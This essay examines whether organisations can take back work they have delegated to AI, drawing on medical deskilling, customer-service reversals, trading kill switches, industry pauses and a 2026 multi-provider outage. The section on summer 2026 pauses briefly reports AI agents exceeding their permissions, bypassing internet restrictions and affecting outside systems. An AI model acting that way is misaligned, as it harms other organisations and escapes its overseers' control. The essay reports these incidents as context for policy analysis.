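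METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part regardless of AI. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason, but the study's design can't separate the two effects. The result also doesn't show deskilling, since these developers had a median of 10 years' experience and could presumably have done the work without AI, though slowly.

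An organisation could easily underestimate how much it would lose by withdrawing AI, as METR's results show. In the second round, AI appeared to save returning developers 18% of their time and new ones 4%, though both figures were compatible with no saving. METR considers them too low because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing from the experiment. A company that tested a week without AI, and let its teams volunteer, would probably make the same mistake. The teams that could cope would sign up, and the company would conclude that it could switch the system off with fairly little loss.

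### When a doctor with AI is better than a practised doctor alone

Using AI may still be right even if it makes doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. Patients care whether somebody finds the adenoma, not whether the doctor could have found it alone.

Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Yet at their own centres, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than the 28.4% before AI was introduced. They suspect that some trials exaggerated the benefit because doctors in the comparison group had grown used to AI and performed below their normal standard without it.

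AI may help very experienced doctors only a little or not at all. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* found no benefit in a randomised trial with highly experienced endoscopists. The junior doctors in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* did benefit, as did the less experienced Norwegians. So the argument for accepting some deskilling is strongest for beginners, who also have the most left to learn.

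The benefit of the extra detections is also uncertain. Many are tiny adenomas, and according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy leads to fewer cancers or deaths. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that doctors in the study found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths.

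Still, AI will probably improve, and in other kinds of work it may already be far ahead, so it is worth granting the argument its best numbers. Take the 8-point gain from the trials and the 6-point loss from Poland, and suppose that a rusty doctor with AI does just as well as a practised one with AI:

| | AI on | AI off | Lost by switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who have stayed in practice | 36% | 28% | 8 points |
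| Doctors who have grown rusty | 36% | 22% | 14 points |

A hospital that never used AI would find adenomas in 28% of examinations. One that used it and let its doctors' skills decline would find them more often overall, as long as the AI worked more than 43% of the time. On these numbers, accepting the deskilling is an easy decision, and a hospital that refused would be failing its patients.

That same decision makes switching off the AI harder to justify. A hospital whose doctors are out of practice loses 14 points instead of 8, so each day without AI does 75% more damage. By the earlier rule for using the switch, the probability of harm from the AI should also be 75% higher before the hospital turns it off. If the threshold was once 4%, it should now be 7%. It would rise further if restoration also took longer.

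Of the 14 points lost when the AI is switched off, 8 are what the AI contributes, and losing them is just a sign that the tool is useful. The other 6 are a loss that helps nobody, and a hospital could avoid it by keeping its doctors in practice, if it was willing to have them do some examinations without AI.

Practice can bring back those 6 points but never the other 8. After ten years of AI, patients and courts may no longer accept 28%. Doctors who had recovered all 6 points would then still fall short, and the hospital could meet the new standard only by buying another AI.

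## Companies that returned customer service to people

The Polish doctors still had their jobs when the AI was off. A company that has let its staff go must find people before it can take the work back. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia both decided that AI could replace customer service staff. Both later changed course without much difficulty, but neither switched its AI off.

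### Klarna's assistant and the return to hiring

Klarna's assistant, built with OpenAI, answers customers' questions in a chat window and deals with refunds and returns. In a press release of 27 February, Klarna (2024) said the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two-thirds of the company's customer service chats and, by its estimate, the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from 11.

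Klarna had already stopped hiring almost everyone except engineers in September 2023. By August 2024 it had shrunk from about 5,000 positions to 3,800, almost entirely by not replacing people who left, according to Silicon UK's *Klarna Says AI Chatbots Helped Remove 1,200 Positions*.

In May 2025, about 15 months after the press release, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that this had resulted in "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Management seems to have made the decision itself. But Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that the recruitment drive had produced only two freelance agents by then. A spokesperson told her that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left and was "very much still AI-first".

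Klarna had also never stopped using people. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that in May 2025 outside contractors were supplying a few thousand human agents, whom Klarna hoped to replace with its new freelancers. The freelancers would therefore have mainly replaced other people, and the AI assistant would have kept its share of the work. By June, Siemiatkowski was presenting human service as something for VIPs (Davis, 2025, *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service*).

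In February 2026 Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 800 customer service agents (Fortune, 2026), up from 700 before the company started hiring people again. At the time, Siemiatkowski expected Klarna to shrink from 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, without layoffs (Fortune, 2026). In November, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* announced another assistant, which shops, makes bookings and drafts emails for customers.

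Outsiders can't check that measure, which depends on how long a person would have spent on each conversation. If 700 people each work 160 hours a month, they have just under three minutes for each of 2.3 million conversations, but Klarna said customers used to need 11 minutes. Both figures could be right if agents handled three or four chats at once, or if Klarna left out conversations that the assistant had passed on to a person. The assistant may have passed on many. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it in 2024, said it recited the company's documents accurately, quickly handed him over to a human and worked "basically as a filter".

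The drop in quality is just as hard to check. Klarna had reported equal satisfaction in 2024, and Siemiatkowski gave no figure in his 2025 remarks. Perhaps the assistant did well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, which an average would hide. Klarna's *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026) mentions "AI-enabled productivity gains" in its discussion of operating costs but does not separate out customer service.

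### The Commonwealth Bank's 45 posts

The Commonwealth Bank delegated a narrower task, the first sorting of incoming calls, to a voice bot. In late July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, and American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bot was to replace 45 of them. The bank said the bot was already reducing calls by 2,000 a week.

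Its staff described the opposite in the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, where members say that call volumes were rising while managers offered overtime and put team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and says a hearing was set for 25 August. By 21 August the bank had reversed the job cuts. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) reports that the bank admitted its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that the bank also conceded that workloads had increased, and that its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said it had apologised to staff.

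Even if the bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week was accurate, it looks like a weak reason to cut 45 posts. That is about 44 calls a week for each post, or nine a day. At ten minutes a call, nine calls take an hour and a half a day. The bot may also have shortened the calls it passed on, which this estimate leaves out, but it would have had to shorten them a lot to justify the cuts.

The bank offered the 45 a choice of keeping their jobs, moving elsewhere in the bank or leaving. The episode took about four weeks, and the bank didn't have to recruit or train anyone because it changed its mind before the staff had gone. Had it waited until they left, it would have lost both its fallback and the people best placed to contradict its claims about call volumes. The bank also kept using the bot. It is unclear how many of the 45 chose to stay, or whether their posts still exist in 2026.

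### Why taking the work back was easy

Customer service is fairly quick to learn. Siemiatkowski thought Klarna could recruit some of its new agents from among its customers, which would be impractical for a job that requires long training, such as surgery. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a large field study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of novices much more than that of experienced agents, apparently by passing on the habits of the better agents. If suggestions on a screen can convey that much of the skill, a newcomer could probably learn it from a colleague in weeks or months.

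The work was also written down, so a new employee could read the same documents that Klarna's bot recited to Orosz. Trained people were available too, either at Klarna's contractors or still working at the bank. Neither company had to compete for them with hundreds of others that had lost the same AI on the same day.

Both companies could also take back as much work as they liked and leave the rest with the AI, so neither case tests a shutdown. But Klarna could probably survive one. If its contractors employ 3,000 agents, and the assistant really does the work of 800, a shutdown would give each agent about 27% more to do. For a few months, until new agents arrived, customers would wait longer and the contractors would pay for a lot of overtime. A defender of the off switch can fairly say that this is far less serious than what happened in Bengal.

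McDonald's went further than either company. Ivanova reports that it ended a trial of AI order-taking at its drive-throughs after three years, and that the system once gave a customer an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. Even after three years of delegating the task, a restaurant can teach somebody to take orders in a few days.

### Work that takes ten years to learn

Suppose instead that an engineering firm delegates the checking of bridge designs to AI and lets most of its senior checkers go, and that a good checker needs ten years of practice. If the firm later loses confidence in the AI, it can't train replacements in time. It still has the design codes, but a beginner can't learn from them why an experienced engineer distrusts a drawing that satisfies them all.

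The firm can still hire checkers from its rivals, which may work well if no other firm is looking. But higher pay mostly moves experienced checkers between firms. It may bring a few out of retirement, but it can't produce new ones in less than ten years. In customer service, by contrast, higher pay attracts people who can learn the job within months.

A shortage of this kind also takes a long time to appear. Imagine a profession that takes in 100 trainees a year, each of whom trains for ten years and then works for another 30. It has 1,000 trainees and 3,000 qualified members. Now suppose that employers, impressed by AI, take no trainees for five years and then start again at the old rate:

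| Years since hiring stopped | Trainees | Qualified members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 (hiring resumes) | 500 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 500 | 3,000 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

For ten years the fallback looks as strong as ever, because people who started before the hiring pause are still qualifying. By the time the number of qualified members has fallen by 500, the training schemes are full again and the managers who stopped hiring have probably moved on. The Commonwealth Bank's mistake came to light in four weeks because customers kept calling, but a firm gets no comparable signal when it fails to hire a 23-year-old it would have needed at 33.

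### Whether companies are still hiring beginners

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that AI is already reducing this supply. It uses the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month and sorts occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with the rest (89 is 19% less than 110). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

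Employers are hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, though those already in such jobs are not losing them any faster than before. The drop in hiring is mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) also reports that employment has fallen among young people in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and risen among experienced workers in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Using AI this way is sensible for each firm, but it means fewer people get that practice.

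Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and they list several reasons for caution. The gap between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed is 18 percentage points, but it falls to 9 when they account for the share of graduates in each occupation. Education may be a rival explanation, or it may be part of how AI has its effect, since AI is good at what schools teach. The gap is also much smaller in a large national government survey, at about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll records over the same period.

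Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame remote work rather than AI for the fall in juniors' share of new hires. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the same ones that AI can help with, and supervising and teaching a beginner is harder when everyone is at home. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, exposure to AI and to remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in that share. When they estimated the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

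The timing gives them some support. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. Economists at the New York Fed also find that unemployment among young graduates started rising before AI had spread widely.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll records, and the 18-point gap Brynjolfsson's team had found shrank only to 15. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in junior hiring. They suspect the disagreement comes from the data, because Lambert and Schindler rely on online CVs and classify juniors by role, whereas the payroll study classifies them by age. Nobody has settled this, and *The Capability Transfer*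 (2026) quotes the European Central Bank as saying the evidence doesn't yet allow the pattern to be attributed to either cause.

The unemployment rate is a poor measure of whether graduates are learning their professions. A civil engineering graduate who manages a shop counts as employed but isn't learning to check bridges. *The Capability Transfer* cites New York Fed figures for mid-2026 that put unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6% and underemployment, meaning work in jobs that don't normally need a degree, at 42%. Underemployment was common long before ChatGPT, so the 42% is not evidence against AI.

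The cause of weak junior hiring matters to anyone who hopes to reverse a delegation to AI. If AI is the cause, employers who gave up AI would have a reason to hire beginners again. If remote work is the main cause, switching off the AI would not make beginners any easier to teach. Lambert and Schindler are fairly optimistic because they think better management can solve the problems of remote work.

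Even the full 19% gap would do only limited damage for a long time. If the imaginary profession took in 81 trainees a year instead of 100, it would have 190 fewer qualified members after 20 years, or about 6% fewer. The danger is greater if the gap keeps widening, or if a profession stops training people because everyone in it expects AI to do the work.

Employers may also underinvest in beginners for a reason that has little to do with AI. Lambert and Schindler cite a field experiment by Pallais, which found that hiring an inexperienced worker reveals that person's ability to other employers. The first employer takes the risk and the others can share the benefit, so firms hire fewer beginners than would be best overall. An engineering firm that trained ten extra juniors in case it lost its AI would pay for all ten. If the AI then failed, a rival that had trained nobody could offer them more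 money.

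## Withdrawing alone under competition: automated trading and the AI companies' pauses

A firm that gives up its AI can lose customers as well as staff to a rival that still has the faster or cheaper system. Share trading is a good place to measure these losses because computers took over from people on trading floors about a generation ago, exchanges record every order, and each firm can stop its own programs at any time.

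### The off switch that trading firms must have

European Union law requires firms that trade by algorithm to have an off switch. Under Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), they must be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange they use. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, describes it in *Kill functionality* (2017) as essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly.

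The American market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject an order if it would break a credit limit, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it seems to be a duplicate. It does not mention a kill switch. The broker must manage the financial controls itself and review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify the system. FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, still gave the rule its own section in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

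Knight Capital, a New Jersey trading firm, lost heavily because it stopped trading too late. On 1 August 2012, a software fault made it place millions of unintended trades within 45 minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) puts the losses at more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, which took the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. Knight was the first firm that the SEC, the American securities regulator, pursued under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

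Even a perfect switch would have left Knight with whatever it had already bought, since cancelling an order doesn't undo completed trades. But a trading firm that stops in time loses little more than the afternoon's profits. It can restart the next morning, and no customer is waiting for it to clear a backlog. Short stops in trading are therefore about the strongest case for the off-switch reply. It is harder for a firm to stay stopped and have people do the work instead.

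### Why a firm that returned to human speed would lose

Many of the fastest programs belong to market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell a share and make their money from the small difference between the two prices. Suppose a market maker is offering to sell a British share at £10.00.

1. The price of a related asset jumps, perhaps an index future in Chicago, and the share is now worth £10.02.
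2. Every fast firm sees this at practically the same moment and knows that the offer at £10.00 is out of date.
3. The market maker sends a message cancelling its offer, while its rivals send orders to buy at £10.00.
4. The exchange deals with the messages for each share one at a time, roughly in the order they arrive. If the cancellation is first, the market maker is safe. If a rival's order is first, the market maker has sold for £10.00 something worth £10.02, and everybody else gets a message saying they were too late.

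Economists call this latency arbitrage. It was hard to measure because ordinary market data leave out failed messages, so nobody could see who had lost. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) draws on data from Britain's financial regulator, which used its legal powers to obtain every message to and from the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest listed companies. The data contain 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in late 2015.

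They found an average of 537 races a day in the shares of each of the hundred largest companies, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the races accounted for about 22% of trading volume. The average race was worth only about £2, but the total is around £60 million a year in Britain and, by their estimate, $5 billion a year in shares worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The worldwide figure is much less certain than the count of races because it extrapolates from nine weeks of London data to every other stock market.

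A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen, which is at least 25,000 times the usual winning margin. A market maker that went back to human traders would therefore lose every race over one of its own offers. If the out-of-date offer were always its own, it would lose about £1,070 a day on each company's shares (537 races at £2), or about £107,000 a day across a hundred companies. It could protect itself by asking £10.03 instead of £10.00, but then customers would buy from somebody else.

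This is an upper limit, and slower firms do survive. In the theoretical model that Aquilina and colleagues use, a slow firm loses every race over its own offers but can still break even on the rest of its business. In the London data, firms outside the six most active racers supplied 58% of the offers that racers picked off. But those firms were presumably still using computers, and being a thousandth of a second behind is a much smaller handicap than being a quarter of a second behind.

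The penalty also depends on the firm's business. Races cost investors about 0.005% of what they trade, or £5 on a £100,000 purchase. A pension fund that buys shares to keep for ten years could go back to placing its orders by telephone and lose little to the races, though it might face other costs, whereas a market maker that did the same would be giving up its business.

### What a shared rule could do about the races

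As a remedy, Aquilina and colleagues favour frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect messages for a short interval, instead of handling them one at a time, and then carry out all the possible trades together at one price. A firm would gain nothing from arriving a few microseconds early. They estimate that removing the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. Budish had been arguing for a change of this kind since 2015, so he was not a neutral judge of it.

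Under such a rule, a market maker could safely stop spending money on microwave links and faster chips, because its rivals would have no use for theirs either. But if the exchange held an auction every tenth of a second, a computer could respond to news before the next auction and a person could not. For people to compete, the interval would have to be at least several seconds, and probably longer if they were supposed to think. So a shared rule can end the race for faster equipment without making human work competitive again.

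The rule might not be adopted even though it would save money overall, because the six firms that win 82% of the races, and the businesses that sell them speed, have good reason to keep things as they are.

### What happened when firms stopped together on 6 May 2010

Firms might avoid the losses of withdrawing alone by withdrawing at the same time. On 6 May 2010, many American trading firms did roughly that without planning to. Two regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, investigated and published *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010). *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman 2010), a speech by an SEC official, explains how the investigators worked and what the firms told them.

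Trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 that afternoon, one large investor started selling 75,000 contracts through a program that had no limit on price or speed. Standing offers to buy were already shrinking. They fell from about 100,000 contracts that morning to 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 some four minutes later. The price fell 5% in five minutes. Anyone watching only the offers closest to the current price would have had little warning, because those had stayed steady for most of the afternoon.

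The fall then spread to individual shares because many firms cut back or stopped trading to protect themselves. In interviews, they told the investigators that prices were moving too fast and that they were hitting their own limits on risk and losses. They also could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault, which would have made trading impossible, and they were reluctant to trade even if the prices were real.

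Each of these decisions was sensible, and a regulator inspecting any one firm would probably have approved, but together they left almost nobody to buy. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later, and then rose by more than a quarter within five minutes. Berman was struck that nobody in the market had found $25 million to buy them at the 23% discount. Hundreds of other shares and funds briefly fell much further, some to a penny or less. Trades at a penny are possible because some firms leave offers to buy at absurd prices that they never expect anyone to accept, and a sale can reach these once the serious offers have gone.

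Researchers still disagree about what started the crash. Berman rejected the claim that high-frequency traders (firms that make very large numbers of trades at very high speed) directly caused it, although he said they "did ride that wave down". He also rejected the claim that they steadied the market. Seventeen of them did 40% to 50% of the trading by value that day, about their usual share, and their activity dropped considerably after 2:45.

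One pause seems to have helped. CME Group's exchange, which runs the E-Mini, automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, though everyone could still enter, change or cancel orders. CME Group (2010) testified that the price rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 in the three minutes after trading restarted. The company was praising its own equipment, and the price might have recovered anyway. But the large investor kept selling as the price rose, so the recovery didn't depend on that investor stopping.

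During the halt, no firm could lose E-Mini trades by holding back, because nobody else was trading it either. When the firms chose to stop trading in the share market, those still selling found fewer buyers each minute. Berman compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd is standing and half is sitting. Regulators responded with a rule that all exchanges would pause trading in a share if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. The rule at first covered companies in the S&P 500.

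But the five-second halt applied only to the E-Mini contract, and the worst prices in individual shares came after it, while the E-Mini was recovering. The halt was also much too short for people to take over. It let the programs and their supervisors reassess their orders, and then the programs continued trading.

The crash is an imperfect guide to AI because the programs of 2010 mostly followed rules that people had written, and the firms had set many of the limits themselves. A firm whose trading system had learned its own strategy might find it harder to predict when the system would pull back, or to write simpler rules for a fallback. Still, the crash required only that many firms had handed over the same function and had similar reasons to stop, not that their programs were intelligent.

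### The cost of stopping alone and the cost of stopping together

The withdrawal cost, *W* in the earlier rule for using the switch, can be split into two parts:

*W* = *L* + *R*

*R* is what the owner loses to rivals by stopping, and *L* is everything else it loses by stopping. In the earlier example of a possible $1 billion harm, if *L* is $20 million and *R* is $180 million, an owner who has to stop alone should wait until the harm is 20% likely. If a rule makes all its rivals stop too, *R* falls to zero and the owner should stop when the harm is 2% likely.

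Most of *R* is money that one firm loses and another gains, so a government considering the whole industry could ignore much of it. The individual owner still bears the loss, which in this example accounts for nine-tenths of the reason to leave the system running.

Stopping together raises *L*, though, because people can't cover for one another when they all lose the same function at once. If *L* tripled to $60 million, the threshold under a shared rule would be 6% instead of 2%. That is still far better than 20%, but the firms that stayed in the market in May 2010 might have thought tripling was too low an estimate.

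### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The companies that build the most capable AI models are in a similar position, except that they compete over months. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models, committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

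In the formula, *R* is small while a company has a lead. A company six months ahead can stop for three months and still be in front, but a company only two weeks ahead can't, and if several companies are close together, none of them can pause for long without falling behind. The new policy therefore allows a pause mainly when Anthropic would lose little by pausing, which may not be when a pause is most needed.

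The change does not prove that competition makes a unilateral pause impossible. Anthropic could still have paused but chose to stop promising that it would, and a company that no longer wants a commitment has its own reasons to say it could not keep it. Within months, Anthropic and its closest rival had both paused some of their work anyway.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in the summer of 2026

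The pauses followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents went beyond what they were allowed to do and affected other organisations' computer systems. Most of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. The details come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and press reports of OpenAI's actions in September.

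| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, described on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, with no end date |
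| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved, according to reports on 28 September |

Anthropic also halted cybersecurity tests that involved outside systems. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces OpenAI's September pause to a new incident on 20 September, but the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents from the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

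A defender of the off switch can take some encouragement from this. Training runs of this size are extremely expensive, the computers cost money even when idle, and no law obliged either company to stop. In September OpenAI stopped without knowing when it would restart, and it held back a finished product that would have put pressure on its competitors. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, two days after the reports that OpenAI had shelved its own. If *R* always determined the outcome, OpenAI would have carried on.

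Most of the pauses were short, and none took an existing service away from customers. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it described its own pause. Customers could keep delegating work to the companies' models, and many got a better model within the week.

The companies may also have risked less by pausing than it appears, because of the timing. Two of the leading companies were dealing with similar incidents in the same summer, so each had some reason to think the other was slowing down too. They were also protecting themselves, since a company whose agents damage somebody else's systems can expect lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers. It therefore bears more of the harm than an owner whose mistakes fall on strangers. The decisions were no less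 sensible for these reasons, but they are weak evidence of whether a company would stop alone when the danger was mainly to other people and its rivals were gaining on it.

A more basic limitation of the pauses as evidence about reversibility is that a company that stops training its next model only delays delegation, and nobody has to take back any work. OpenAI came closest to a real withdrawal in September, when it decided to stop using its most capable models with tools, a restriction it defined broadly. AI companies rely on such models in their own research. How much OpenAI's researchers got done without them, and whether they switched to slightly older ones, would be better evidence about reversibility than the length of any training pause.

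### Whom a shared rule would have to bind

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for acting together in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on how fast to proceed, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but left the pace of development to coordination.

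This is roughly what the formula predicts. Evaluators cost a company some money and cause it some embarrassment, but they needn't put it months behind, as slowing down alone might. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the Indian news agency ANI. By contrast, ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, since a company could delay its own model, as Meta had.

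Zuckerberg's view is reasonable when the danger comes from a fault in one company's model. That company should stop, and making its rivals stop too would waste their time. The argument fails when the danger comes from the speed of the whole industry, or when the company that ought to stop expects to lose its competitive position by doing so. Meta's delay shows that a company may accept some loss, but not how large a loss Meta or any other company would accept.

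On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Such an agreement may improve how each company manages its risks, but it does little about *R*, because a company thinking of stopping still has to guess whether the others will. Amodei's coordination would face the same problem unless somebody could check who was training what. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may also breach competition law, a problem a government rule would avoid.

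A rule has to cover the rivals who would otherwise gain. The 2010 halt in the E-Mini left the share market open, where prices then collapsed. An American rule on training would similarly leave out companies in China, and a rule for the largest developers would leave out smaller ones that were catching up. Either rule would reduce the penalty for stopping, perhaps by enough, but a company would still have to judge how far the rivals it left out could get in the meantime.

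Competition can also make it hard for an organisation that uses AI to withdraw it alone. A bank that returned its loan decisions to people would be slower and more expensive than a bank that didn't, and its customers could leave within weeks, but a hospital without nearby competitors might lose no patients. Competition is most likely to block a withdrawal when customers can switch quickly, choose on small differences in speed or price, and don't come back. In those cases a common rule could make withdrawal feasible if it binds the firms that would otherwise take the customers and somebody enforces it.

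If every exchange in the world switched to an auction once a minute, market makers could use human traders again without losing to faster rivals. But the switch would not supply the traders. Market makers would all be competing to hire the few people who had done the job before computers took over, most of whom would be close to retirement.

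## The simultaneous AI outage of 3 September 2026

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok (made by SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) all failed for overlapping periods. For about half an hour, a customer who had paid for all three as a precaution might not have had one that worked properly.

### What failed and when

Claude failed first. According to WIRED, Anthropic began reporting "elevated errors", an unusually high number of failed requests, at 6:23 am Pacific time. Grok failed seven minutes later, and ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, failed more than an hour after that.

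| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 am | 9:16 am | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 am | 10:05 am | An outage at a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 am | Fix in place at 8:17 am; incident closed at 9:55 am | A routing error |

OpenAI's times come from its spokesperson Kathleen Chaykowski, who told WIRED that a "routing error" had made both products unavailable "for some users across platforms". The company's status updates suggest a slower recovery. Pulsetic's copy of them, *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026), shows OpenAI still monitoring the recovery at 8:50 am and closing the incident at 9:55 am. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) also mentions a second period of errors at OpenAI. All three services were therefore disrupted at the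 same time for at least 34 minutes, and for up to 93 if ChatGPT's errors lasted until Claude recovered.

Many news reports listed Google's Gemini as a fourth system that failed. Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), an article in a Slovenian computer magazine, dates Gemini's failure to between 7:45 and 8:15 am Pacific time. But Google's status page recorded no incident, and Google did not answer WIRED's questions. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the companies confirmed the outages, including Gemini's. However, an AI wrote that summary, and Google does not appear to have confirmed an outage.

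Complaints from users are a poor guide to which company has failed. Geo News' *Major AI platforms reportedly suffer widespread outages* (2026) reports that Downdetector, a site that collects such complaints, also showed problems that morning at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for much of the internet. But Cloudflare said its services were operating normally, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. The complaints about Gemini came in almost exactly the same half hour as OpenAI's routing error, so people who had lost access to ChatGPT may have slowed Gemini by switching to it, or some of them may have blamed the wrong company.

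### Whether the outages had a common cause

Claude and Grok may have failed for the same reason. Claude's errors began within minutes of Grok's, and Anthropic blamed infrastructure. After the outage, SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", companies that rent its computers, without naming them. ITPro points out that Anthropic had signed a deal in May to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, one of SpaceXAI's data centres in Memphis.

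This is good circumstantial evidence, but no company has confirmed the link. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not said whether its trouble was related to Memphis, and Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED. Anthropic also rents computers from Amazon, Google and others, so the fault could have been somewhere else. Most Claude models had recovered by 8:25 am, well before Grok. This may be because Anthropic moved their work from Memphis to other data centres, or because it was fixing a separate fault.

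ChatGPT's failure needs a different explanation, because nobody has reported that OpenAI rents computers in Memphis. Some users on X suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since they had more than an hour to switch before ChatGPT failed. A similar rush may have happened in June 2024, when ChatGPT and Claude were both down. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that a surge in requests during that outage pushed the AI search engine Perplexity over capacity. But Perplexity relied partly on other companies' models, so it may have had more than one problem that day.

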